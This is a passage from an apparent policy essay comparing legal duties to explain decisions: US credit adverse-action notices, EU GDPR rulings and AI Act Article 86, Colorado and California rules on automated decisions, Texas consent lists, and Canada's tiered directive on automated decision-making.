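The duty has clearly led lenders to build at least a system for filling in letters. It is much less certain that it leads them to build better models, because a lender with good explanation software has less need to simplify its models, and a lender with poor software may not notice that it needs to. The student lender Earnest had been required to give applicants specific reasons since it began lending, yet Massachusetts alleged that its system could not produce the real ones.

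A better test would compare models that the same lender uses for different purposes. A lender must send a notice when it refuses an application, but not when it decides who gets an advertisement or which overdue customer to call first. If the models it uses to decide applications were consistently simpler than its other models, with similar data and similar amounts of money at stake, that would be evidence for the effect. It would not be conclusive, because bank supervisors and fair-lending law also give lenders reasons to keep those models simple.

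If the duty does hold lenders back, it has a drawback. Knight (2024) argued that newer methods of assessing credit fit badly with ECOA because they draw on a vast and changing set of factors, some with no intuitive relation to repayment. He doubted that notices about such factors could help people contest a decision or improve their credit. Someone who thinks the duty works well could agree and conclude that lenders should not use those factors. The disagreement is about how much borrowers gain from their use, which probably varies by factor. A record of rent payments might help someone with no credit history get a loan, but the type of shop she visits seems a poor basis for refusing her one, even if it predicts default well.

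### Whether notices expose discrimination

Selbst and Barocas think the notice does a poor job of deterring discrimination, the Senate committee's main purpose for it. It makes open discrimination harder, since a lender that refuses people for their race would have to lie about it in writing. But a lender can still refuse people based on a proxy for race and truthfully give that proxy as the reason.

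Unintended discrimination is even harder to find this way. Suppose a lender refuses 30 percent of White applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants, mainly because of a rule about time in a job. Each person it refuses gets one accurate letter citing length of employment. From that letter, the applicant can't learn the two refusal rates or tell whether a different rule would have predicted repayment just as well with a smaller gap. Someone who had a thousand of these letters and knew each applicant's race might find the pattern.

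Selbst and Barocas would therefore look beyond the model to how people developed it. A lender could record which alternatives it considered, why it rejected them and what constraints it faced. An outsider could then judge whether the lender had taken reasonable care, even if the relationships in the model were too odd to assess by intuition. ECOA does not require this kind of report on the lender's conduct.

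### Penalties and inspections

How far the duty disciplines lenders depends on the consequences of ignoring it. ECOA lets an applicant sue for her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000, and her legal costs. Few lawyers would take a case over a letter if they couldn't recover their fees. In a class action, though, punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A large lender that sent 100,000 people the same vague letter would therefore owe at most $5 per letter in punitive damages. If the chance of such a suit were one in 50, the expected cost would be ten cents a letter, and tailoring each letter might well cost more.

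Actual losses have no such cap but are hard to prove. Terry Fischl, for example, soon found a cheaper loan, so GMAC's bad letter seems to have cost him little. Regulation B also excuses an inadvertent error in a notice if the lender corrects it upon discovering it. Most courts have read a 2003 amendment to the FCRA as allowing only regulators to enforce the FCRA's notice requirement, so Fischl could probably bring only half of his case today.

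Ben-Shahar and Schneider suspected that weak penalties were typical of disclosure laws. They wrote that a company that cared only about what courts were likely to do to it would usually conclude "not much." Most failures to disclose do too little harm to be worth a lawsuit. Patients rarely sue over consent except as an addition to a malpractice claim.

A regulator's examiners, unlike applicants, can check whether the reasons a lender gives match its decisions. A lender must generally keep a consumer's application, and the reasons it gave for refusing her, for 25 months, so examiners can take a sample of these files and compare each letter with the decision behind it. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had looked at credit card lenders using complex models and found that some had not properly checked whether their methods picked out the true principal reasons. The agency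 told them to do so. This suggests that inspections can help, and that the duty alone did not get these lenders to run the checks.

### The 2026 amendment to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued the rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977. Under the test, a policy with unequal effects was still lawful if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The CFPB now reads ECOA as covering only intentional discrimination. Using a neutral factor still counts as intentional discrimination if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for race, sex or another protected trait, but someone has to prove that intent.

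As NCLC points out, the rule did not change the duties to send notices and keep records, so examiners can still check a lender's reasons, but the lender has one less reason to worry about what they find. Under the effects test, a lender whose job-tenure requirement produced unequal results might have had to explain why it used that requirement and whether another would do. This second explanation, owed to a court or regulator, covered what the letter to the applicant leaves out.

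The lender may still owe it in some cases. The Fair Housing Act has its own version of the effects test for mortgages and other housing-related loans, and several states apply one to credit generally. A court could also reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. NCLC, which opposes the rule, reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance had sued to have it set aside, partly on the ground that the agency had not properly answered the comments it received. The public sent more than 60,000 comments, although it had only 32 days to do so.

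Another part of the rule affects who gets a letter. Regulation B forbids lenders to discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. The old version also covered acts and practices, such as advertising only to certain groups. The new one covers only statements, including images, that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment. NCLC predicts that lenders will use targeted online advertising to steer some groups away from their best products. A lender owes no reasons to someone who never applies, and keeps no file on her that an examiner could inspect.

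In August 2026 the CFPB also announced that it would stop publishing consumers' narratives of their complaints about financial companies. According to Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, the bureau was concerned that the narratives are one-sided. They are, and a complaint that a lender gave a false reason doesn't show that it did, but the narratives let outsiders compare many applicants' accounts. Researchers and journalists without access to a lender's files now have one less way to find out whether it sends the same text to most of the people it refuses.

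## Explanation rights in data protection and AI law

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. Newer laws give people a right to an explanation because software made or shaped a decision about them, and these laws cover jobs, schooling and insurance as well as credit. Legislators and courts have therefore had to decide how large a part the software must play before anyone owes an explanation, which ECOA does not address.

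### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let her give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

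Article 15 lets people ask a company what data it holds on them. If the company makes automated decisions of this kind, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved." The company normally has a month to answer.

The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" could mean an explanation of the system or of one decision. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it meant only the system. The same words appear in the articles on what a company must disclose when it collects data, before any decision has been made. Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights.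 A general description of a scoring system does little to help someone contest her own score.

### Who owes the explanation

The EU's Court of Justice first had to decide which company a rejected borrower should ask for an explanation. A lender had turned down a German woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only passed scores to lenders.

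If SCHUFA was right, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. The bureau would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the lending decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In Case C-634/21, decided on December 7, 2023, the Court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused nearly everyone with a poor score.

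This was a sensible result, but it depends on how strongly the bank relied on OQ's score, which she has no easy way to find out. The bureau can also explain only the score, and the lender may have had other reasons. American law deals with this by requiring the lender to give its own reasons as well as the factors behind any bureau score.

### Formulas, counterfactuals and trade secrets

*SCHUFA* left open what a company must disclose, which the Court decided on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check had marked her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting that her credit was particularly good.

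The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, and that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The ruling largely ended the academic dispute, because the Court described the right as covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case.

A company can't meet the duty by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse it from giving an explanation that is. The Court objected to explanations people can't follow, not to the use of numbers. Most applicants could read the five-factor credit scorecard in a minute, even though it is also a formula.

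The Court suggested that a company could explain a decision by telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. CK would have learned more from this counterfactual explanation than from a list of data categories. But the Court offered it as one acceptable method and did not say which change the company must describe. As Barocas and colleagues had warned, a company could choose a harmless change and leave out a factor it would rather not discuss.

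Its approach to trade secrets is the most useful part of the judgment. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a company's secrets, but the Court held that a country may not decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This lets someone other than the company check whether the secret is real. The remedy is slow, though. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough, more than five years before the Court of Justice explained how much the law required.

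### What companies sent to people who asked

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (2020), Dexe, Ledendal and Franke tested the right by having customers ask seven insurers how their premiums had been set. Together, the insurers held 90 to 95 percent of the Swedish home insurance market. Some sent lists of factors, others gave examples or described the logic of their pricing, and some discussed the legal basis for using the data. At least three probably took longer to respond than the law allows.

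Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) extended this to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden in *Explaining automated decision-making*. They again found omissions and large differences in how companies responded. Differing translations of the law may explain some of this. The English text has "meaningful," while the Dutch has a word closer to "useful" and the Polish one closer to "important." The Court of Justice later compared these versions in CK's case and concluded that they complement each other, so the information must be both relevant and understandable.

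An insurer that gave little explanation did not necessarily break the law. The duty to explain the logic is only certain to apply to automated decisions with serious effects, and an insurer could argue that pricing home insurance doesn't have such effects. The samples are also small, and a company may answer one customer better than another. But the Swedish study covered nearly the whole market, so customers there could not have found consistently good explanations by switching insurers.

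In *"Please understand we cannot provide further information"* (2022), Wulf and Seizov surveyed 439 people about how they expected companies to inform them about automated processing, then analyzed the disclosures of 100 companies and organizations. The respondents wanted clear explanations that they could act on, and the disclosures fell well short. Surveys tend to overstate demand, because respondents can ask for a good explanation without giving anything up, but the content analysis doesn't depend on whether anyone would have read the disclosures.

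All three studies predate the 2025 judgment, so they show how companies read a vague duty before any court had defined it for the whole EU. Repeating the Swedish study now would be an easy way to find out whether the judgment changed how companies read that duty.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people whom the GDPR misses because a human made the final decision. Under Article 86, a person may ask the organization that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the organization based its decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

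The Act's annex of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not include home insurance, so Article 86 would not help the customers in the Swedish study. The article also excludes AI used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone rejected by software without any human involvement would therefore normally rely on the GDPR.

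Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the annex until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because it sits with the Act's remedies and not with the postponed duties. A person could argue that it has applied since August, but the right exists only if the system is high-risk, and legislators also postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. An organization that receives a request before December 2027 will probably reply that no system yet has that status. It may also have little information to pass on, because the developers' duty to document these systems was also postponed until then.

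### Colorado's statute

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Governor Polis signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

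The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company to give an explanation when software "materially influences" a decision that turns someone down or gives them much worse terms. This means the software's output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor. Within 30 days, the company must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also tell them how to find out more, including the product's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable."

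The statute does not require the company to give its reasons. A landlord could send everyone it declined the same boilerplate letter, saying that it had declined the application and that an automated score had contributed. That letter may still be accurate and easy to read. The company has to pass on details about the software only if the developer supplied them, and both may withhold trade secrets as long as they disclose that they have done so. Unlike EU law, the statute does not make the company show the secret to anyone who could check the trade secret claim.

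The human review requirement is more demanding on paper. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, know the principal factors behind the software's output, not simply defer to that output, and have the authority to overturn the decision. A company that took this requirement seriously would need to know the reasons for its decisions, even though the statute does not require it to state them in the letter.

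Because lenders already send federal adverse-action notices, they may use those notices to comply with the state law if the notices also meet the state's requirements. An ordinary notice would not meet them, since it doesn't have to mention software or human review. A lender may add a short statement on both instead of sending a second letter.

### The August draft

The legislature left the details to the Attorney General, who published draft rules on August 11, 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would fill the statute's largest gap by requiring companies to give the principal reasons for a decision. The drafters plainly borrowed from Regulation B. A company would have to describe its reasons accurately, rather than just cite its internal standards or policies, and name any fact that led to an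 automatic refusal. A company that could not explain how its software had influenced a decision would be breaking the law. The CFPB had taken the same position on complex models in the guidance it withdrew in 2025.

In some respects the draft asked for more than Regulation B. A company that relied on an inference about someone had to identify the inference and the data behind it, and a company that relied on a score had to disclose the score. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because software rated her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, and the landlord has to tell her this. If she asks where the data came from, the landlord has to name each source, including whoever supplied the data to a broker. Another sample letter tells a home buyer that her income is above an assistance program's $75,000 limit. Regulation B has never required lenders to reveal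 a threshold like this.

The draft's examples of specific reasons set a lower standard than its rules. It accepted "credit score" as specific, although Regulation B does not accept a low score as a reason. It also accepted "health condition information," which would not tell a patient with several conditions which one mattered. A sample letter to a scholarship applicant cited "financial information contained in your bank statements," which is as vague as the "purchasing history" that the CFPB had considered insufficient. Companies tend to copy official examples, as lenders did with the CFPB's checklist, so these examples could influence companies' explanations more than the rules do.

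The draft also required less of lenders than the statute appears to. A lender could use its federal notice if it added the instructions for learning more and the explanation of the applicant's rights. The lender did not have to describe the software's role, even though the statute accepts a federal notice only if it meets all the state's requirements. A rejected borrower would get the principal reasons for the rejection under federal law but might not learn whether the software had decided her case or only advised a loan officer.

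### Objections from both sides

Business groups mostly objected to the cost and the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, wrote that even adding a state disclosure to a federal notice meant changing computer systems and training staff, and that no company could responsibly build a human review process in a few weeks. It asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Attorney General had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," but the Chamber pointed out that the promise was not binding and did not define those terms.

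The complaint about timing was reasonable. The Attorney General adopted the final rules on November 19, six weeks before they were due to take effect. Companies had known the statutory deadline since May, but they would not have known from the statute alone that they had to prepare a list of principal reasons.

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) made an argument closer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's, warning that if the law covered routine matters such as shift assignments, companies would have to send so many notices that people with serious grievances would get less attention. The risk is real, but the statute already excludes routine scheduling that does not materially affect pay or access to a job. The American Fintech Council wanted explanations of AI lending decisions to match federal adverse-action notices, and the August draft moved substantially toward that.

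Consumer advocates urged the Attorney General to strengthen the rules. EPIC, a privacy group, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the October 26 hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argued in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it, and that companies should record what their human reviewers actually considered. That record would help an investigator more than the letter would, because it could show whether a reviewer had examined the evidence or approved the software's answer in ten seconds.

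### The adopted rules and the lawsuit

The biggest dispute was over when software "materially influences" a decision. The August draft offered two alternative tests, one of which would have made it easier for companies to argue that their tools fell outside the law, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the adopted rules presume a score, ranking or recommendation influenced the decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time she had and whether she was free to disagree.

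This presumption puts the burden on the right party, since a rejected applicant can't know how a recruiter used a score. It also makes the duty harder to avoid by having an employee click "approve."

PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2 that the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection among financial services and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. Including servicing and collection fills a gap in federal law, because ECOA does not require reasons for refusing more credit to a customer who is behind on her payments. The August draft included an example in which software sends such a customer's debt to collections, partly because of where she lives. The Attorney General revised that draft in October and again before adopting the rules, so the August draft's sample letters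 and detailed requirements show what he wanted but may not match what companies must now do.

A lawsuit may delay all of this. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge Colorado's earlier law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. Since the legislature has replaced the law, some of xAI's objections may no longer apply. But until the suspension is resolved, companies that prepare to comply may spend heavily on a duty that nobody enforces in January.

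Even if the state does enforce the law, a consumer can't sue over a bad explanation. Only the Attorney General can, so Terry Fischl would have had to rely on the state to act over his car loan. The statute also gives companies a chance to correct violations.

### California's narrower rules

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses that exceed certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's apply to organizations of any size. California's rules also leave out insurance and government benefits.

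The most important difference is that California covers software only if it replaces human decision-making. A business avoids the rules if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a reason to add a human reviewer, who could improve their decisions, but it could also leave the applicant with no explanation of a score that the reviewer almost always follows. The Court of Justice rejected that result in *SCHUFA*, and Colorado's presumption is meant to prevent it.

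California gives the people it does cover more information than Colorado's statute provides. Before using the software, a business must tell them what kinds of data affect the output, how it will use that output and what happens if they opt out. Afterward, they can ask how the software processed their information, what it produced and how that affected the decision. With some exceptions, the business must let them either opt out beforehand or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

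### A rejected job applicant under each law

Suppose an employer uses software to score 200 applicants and interviews the 50 who score above 70. One applicant scores 61. The software detected a two-year gap in her work history and predicted that she would soon leave the job. Nobody at the employer looks at her application. Here is what she could learn and do if Article 86 already applied.

| Law | What she can learn | What she can do |
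|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request, how the software used her data to reach the result | Contest the decision and bring in a human |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the software's role and the main elements of the decision, unless the GDPR already covers this | No separate right to a review |
| Colorado's statute | The decision and the software's role; on request, the types and sources of data | Correct facts; get human review if commercially reasonable |
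| Colorado's August draft | Also the principal reason, the inference and her score | The same |
| California | On request, how the software used her data, its output and how the employer used it | Opt out or appeal, unless an exception for hiring tools applies |

Colorado's statute requires the least specific explanation, because the employer could send the same letter to all 150 people it rejected. The August draft would require the most specific one, since the employer would have to tell her about the gap and what the software concluded from it. The GDPR, as the Court now reads it, and California's rules should also get her an answer about her own case, but only if she asks. Article 86 might too, depending on how courts interpret "main elements."

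The GDPR does the most to ensure that an explanation is accurate. The employer must describe what it "actually applied," and an authority or court can examine the evidence even if the employer calls it secret. Colorado's draft required accuracy in similar terms, but the applicant would depend on the Attorney General to check the explanation. California's law and Article 86 call for a real account of how the software worked or what role it played, which an invented reason would not provide, but neither gives the applicant an obvious way to discover that a reason was invented.

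All of these laws call for clear language, but none requires anyone to test whether people understand the explanations they get. The Court of Justice has at least ruled out explaining a decision with a formula that nobody can follow. The medical research suggests that many readers will still not understand their explanations, even if a gap in work history is easier to grasp than the risks of surgery.

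How she can use the explanation depends on whether the gap is real. If the software misread a date, any of these laws could help her discover the mistake, and Colorado's expressly lets her correct it. If she did spend two years out of work, a counterfactual would tell her only that she would have got an interview without the gap, which she can't change. Her best argument would be that the gap does not mean she will leave. Colorado does not let her "correct" a prediction, so she would have to persuade a human reviewer to ignore it. The employer must provide a reviewer only if doing so is commercially reasonable.

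## How duties to explain are graded into tiers

A short list of reasons can help a rejected applicant. An examiner checking the lender needs much more, and a customer whose credit limit has gone up may need no explanation. Lawmakers often account for these differences by requiring more explanation in some cases than in others.

### Stakes, recipients and requests

Many laws grade the duty by what is at stake in the decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a company that uses software to choose a web page's color does not have to explain the choice. Some laws for AI developers use a model's capability as a rough measure of the stakes.

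A law can also grade the duty by who receives the explanation. The affected person needs an account she can follow, an expert reviewer may want test results, and a regulator may want the files of many other people. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union required an explanation that she could understand, but let a court or data protection authority examine secrets that she might never see.

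A law can also give everyone a short notice and provide the rest on request. Congress allowed this for credit refusals in 1976, and Colorado's statute also splits disclosure into two steps.

These methods can be combined. CK had a right to an explanation only because the decision affected her significantly, and she also had to ask for it. The weakness of grading by stakes is that somebody has to judge them in advance, often before anything has gone wrong. A right to ask for more takes few resources to provide, but it helps only people who know there is something to ask about.

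### The Texas lists

In most of the United States, doctors have to guess which risks a court would later expect them to have mentioned. Texas removes much of the guesswork by having a panel of six doctors and three lawyers sort procedures into two lists, according to *Informed consent in Texas*, a guide from the malpractice insurer TMLT. Doctors must disclose the risks the panel specifies for each procedure on List A, but they don't have to disclose specific risks for procedures on List B. Justia's *Texas Administrative Code* dates the lists to June 1, 1982.

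List A includes spine operations such as the laminectomy that Jerry Canterbury had. Their risks include impaired muscle function, incontinence and an unstable spine. The list also includes hysterectomy, for which the doctor must mention possible bladder injury and uncontrollable leakage of urine. List B has included appendix removal, hemorrhoid surgery and repair of an inguinal (groin) hernia.

A doctor who gives the List A warnings on the panel's form gains a rebuttable presumption that he met his duty to disclose, which means the court assumes he did unless the patient produces evidence against it. A doctor who doesn't mention the risks of a List B procedure gets the same protection, but one who omits a List A risk is generally presumed negligent. If the panel has not classified a treatment, the ordinary law of consent applies. Under an older rule in the Texas Medical Association's *Texas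 Administrative Code*, using the state's consent form for electroconvulsive therapy also creates the presumption of disclosure.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider asked which of aspirin's 26 side effects a doctor should mention. For listed procedures, the Texas panel decides that kind of question for every doctor in the state, using standard wording that is specific to each procedure.

The lists work less well for unusual patients. Repairing an inguinal hernia carries a small risk of losing the testicle on that side. Most men might accept that risk readily, but a man who wants children and whose other testicle doesn't work would probably want to know about it. He is in a similar position to Maree Whitaker, who had one good eye. Under the Australian test, his surgeon would have to warn him. Under the lists, the operation is on List B, so the patient would start a lawsuit with a presumption against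 him.

A list can also go out of date. The panel has tried to prevent this by reviewing new treatments periodically. The Texas Register's *Medical Treatment and Surgical Procedures Established by the Texas Medical Disclosure Panel* (1982) printed amended lists in December 1982, six months after the originals took effect. Texas Health and Human Services reports that the panel reorganized the lists in December 2023 to make them easy for patients to use.

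There appears to be no published study of whether the lists changed what patients in Texas understand or how often they sue. The form, which the Texas Secretary of State publishes, opens with an assurance that the disclosure "is not meant to scare or alarm you." Texas, like Washington with its decision aids, does not require anyone to test whether the patient understood.

### Key information first

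The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the United States, requires researchers to give everyone all the information in a single document, with the most important part first. Since January 2019, that document has had to begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information" to help people see why they might or might not want to take part. The regulators suggested five topics for this opening: that the project is research and participation is voluntary, what it involves, its risks, its benefits, and the alternatives. The revised rule also requires the information a reasonable person would want, which is close to the *Canterbury* test.

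The rule does not limit the length of the opening or the form, so a research institution can comply by adding a summary to a form that was already too long, which gives the volunteer more to read.

There is little direct evidence on whether these summaries improve understanding. The best related evidence comes from an experiment that predates the requirement. In *A Randomized Trial Comparing Concise and Standard Consent Forms in the START Trial*, Grady and colleagues (2017) assigned the sites of an international HIV study to use either the standard consent form or a much shorter one. Among the more than 4,000 volunteers, about four in five in each group understood that chance would decide which treatment they got.

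Volunteers therefore understood that point about equally well with or without the extra pages. This is a good argument for shorter forms, which save time with no apparent loss of understanding. It is a weaker argument for adding a summary to a long form, because the volunteers with the concise form had no long version to discourage them. Bar-Gill's warning about prominent facts also applies to a summary. If the researchers leave a risk out of it, a volunteer may reasonably conclude that the risk is minor.

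### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government grades its duty to explain by the stakes of the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that makes, or helps officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The 2023 version of the directive set these requirements.

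| Level | Likely impact | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | General explanation of common results, published online | Software may make it |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Individual explanation with any denial or regulatory action, plus a general one online | Software may make it |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Same as Level II | A human must make it |
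| IV | Very high; permanent | Same as Level II | A human must make it |

Canada has four levels but only two kinds of explanation, and someone facing an irreversible decision has no right to a fuller explanation than someone facing a decision with moderate effects. The stakes mainly determine how much experts and officials must see. A Level II system needs a review by at least one outside expert. A Level IV system needs reviews by at least two, as well as approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

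The duty to explain used to have more tiers. In the version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021), a person refused at Level II had to ask for an explanation, while people at Levels III and IV received one with the decision. The 2023 version removed the need to ask.

The Secretariat amended the directive again in the summer of 2025 (IAB Canada, *Policy Summer Reading List*). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for that revision, kept the two kinds of explanation but added requirements to each. The general explanation would include the results of any reviews or audits. When a department refused someone, it would have to describe the principal factors, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights," and how officers had used the software's output. The draft also extended to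 Level I the duty to notify people that software is involved.

Canada's immigration department could find it awkward to describe how its officers used a model's output. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes a model that can approve a student's eligibility but never refuses anyone. It passes applications it can't approve to an officer. The department keeps the model's rules from its officers so that they don't defer to it. An officer who refuses a student can give their own reasons but can't explain why the model didn't approve the application.

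Tiers should at least make clear what officials owe, but Canada's have done this only in part. Officials could look up when they owed an explanation but not how good it had to be. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed explanation among the directive's challenges and risks. According to openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who had worked on the directive, told members of Parliament that people implementing it wanted to know what bar they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

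### Who chooses the tier

In Texas, a panel that won't perform the operation decides which list the operation belongs on. A Canadian department that wants to use software answers the questions that set the software's level, so it has a reason to prefer answers that lead to less work.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25 percent of the maximum is at Level I, and the other cutoffs are at 50 and 75 percent. Under the 2023 version of the directive, only the lowest cutoff affects the explanation, because Level I systems require a general explanation on a web page and systems at all higher levels require individual reasons.

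Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points available, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. A system that scores 48 points for risk, or 28 percent of the maximum, would be at Level II. The deduction would lower its score to 40.8, or 24 percent, which is Level I.

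Giving credit for safeguards is reasonable because they can make a bad decision less likely. But someone who receives a bad decision anyway needs reasons just as much, and at Level I the directive gives her no right to reasons for her own case. A department can earn credit by using software that can produce reasons for its decisions, and as a result it may no longer have to explain them individually.

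The instructions also create an odd incentive. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably strict for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it gives the department the same score as one that reports the lowest risk.

Some rules limit this kind of gaming. The department must publish its results, repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, and be ready to produce evidence for its answers. It also can't lower the level just by carrying out the measures the level requires. To change the level, the department must complete a new assessment.

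A department that wants less work would gain even more by falling outside the directive altogether. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-developed criteria, but not software that sorts them by age or province under rules set by law. The distinction is sensible, but officials will disagree about which rules leave room for judgment. The guide also notes that the directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, whose decisions affect nearly every adult in the country.

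### A claim closed by a model

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* illustrates these problems. The department has to recalculate an unemployment claim when new information arrives, such as a corrected record from an employer, and it receives about 300,000 of these recalculations a year. It planned to have a model predict whether each recalculation in its backlog would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program could then close the claims with no predicted change and send the rest to officers. The department scored the model at 30 points, which put it at Level I.

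For most of these claims, the argument for tiers is strong. If a person's benefit would have stayed the same, a detailed letter explaining why would waste her time and an officer's. If the department sent hundreds of thousands of such letters a year, people might stop opening the ones about real changes. The claims are also terminated or dormant, so few claimants depend on the outcome to pay next week's rent.

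If a woman was paid too little and the model wrongly predicts no change, the program closes the recalculation and she never gets the money. The department described this as the worst case. It reported that the model identified claims with no change 90 percent of the time, which could mean either that the model finds 90 percent of the unchanged claims or that 90 percent of the claims it marks as unchanged really are. In the second case, one in ten of the claims the program closes should have been raised or lowered.

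The level depended on answers that another assessor might have given differently. The department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had all lost work or income, and that the model's process would not be difficult to explain. Neither answer added risk points. Later in the same form, the department said that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations. The only effect of that answer on the score was that the department did not earn a point for safeguards.

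Immigration News Canada reports that the study permit model, which can approve applicants but never refuses them, scored 58 and is at Level II. It is therefore in a higher tier than a system that can lead the government to close a claim without an officer recalculating it. The comparison isn't exact, because the two departments used different versions of the questionnaire. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions, and *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated changes to the criteria and scoring. Canada has kept its tiers open to revision, but the changes make it hard for an outsider to tell whether two departments judged similar risks in the same way.

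Moving the benefits model to Level II might not have helped the woman. At that level the department must give an individual explanation when it denies a benefit, but it could argue that leaving her payments unchanged was not a denial. At Level I, under the 2023 rules, it didn't even have to tell her it was using the software.

The claimant would benefit most from a short notice saying that a model had predicted no change, that the program had closed the recalculation, and that she could ask an officer to do it. The department already does the recalculation for anyone who inquires about their file, and officers check a random sample of the other closed claims. But without a notice, she has no reason to inquire, like a patient who has never heard of a risk. Reserving detailed reasons for serious cases or for people who ask makes sense, but grading the notice itself makes much less sense, because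 a person who doesn't get one can't object to the tier the department put her in.

### Explanations drawn from an impact assessment

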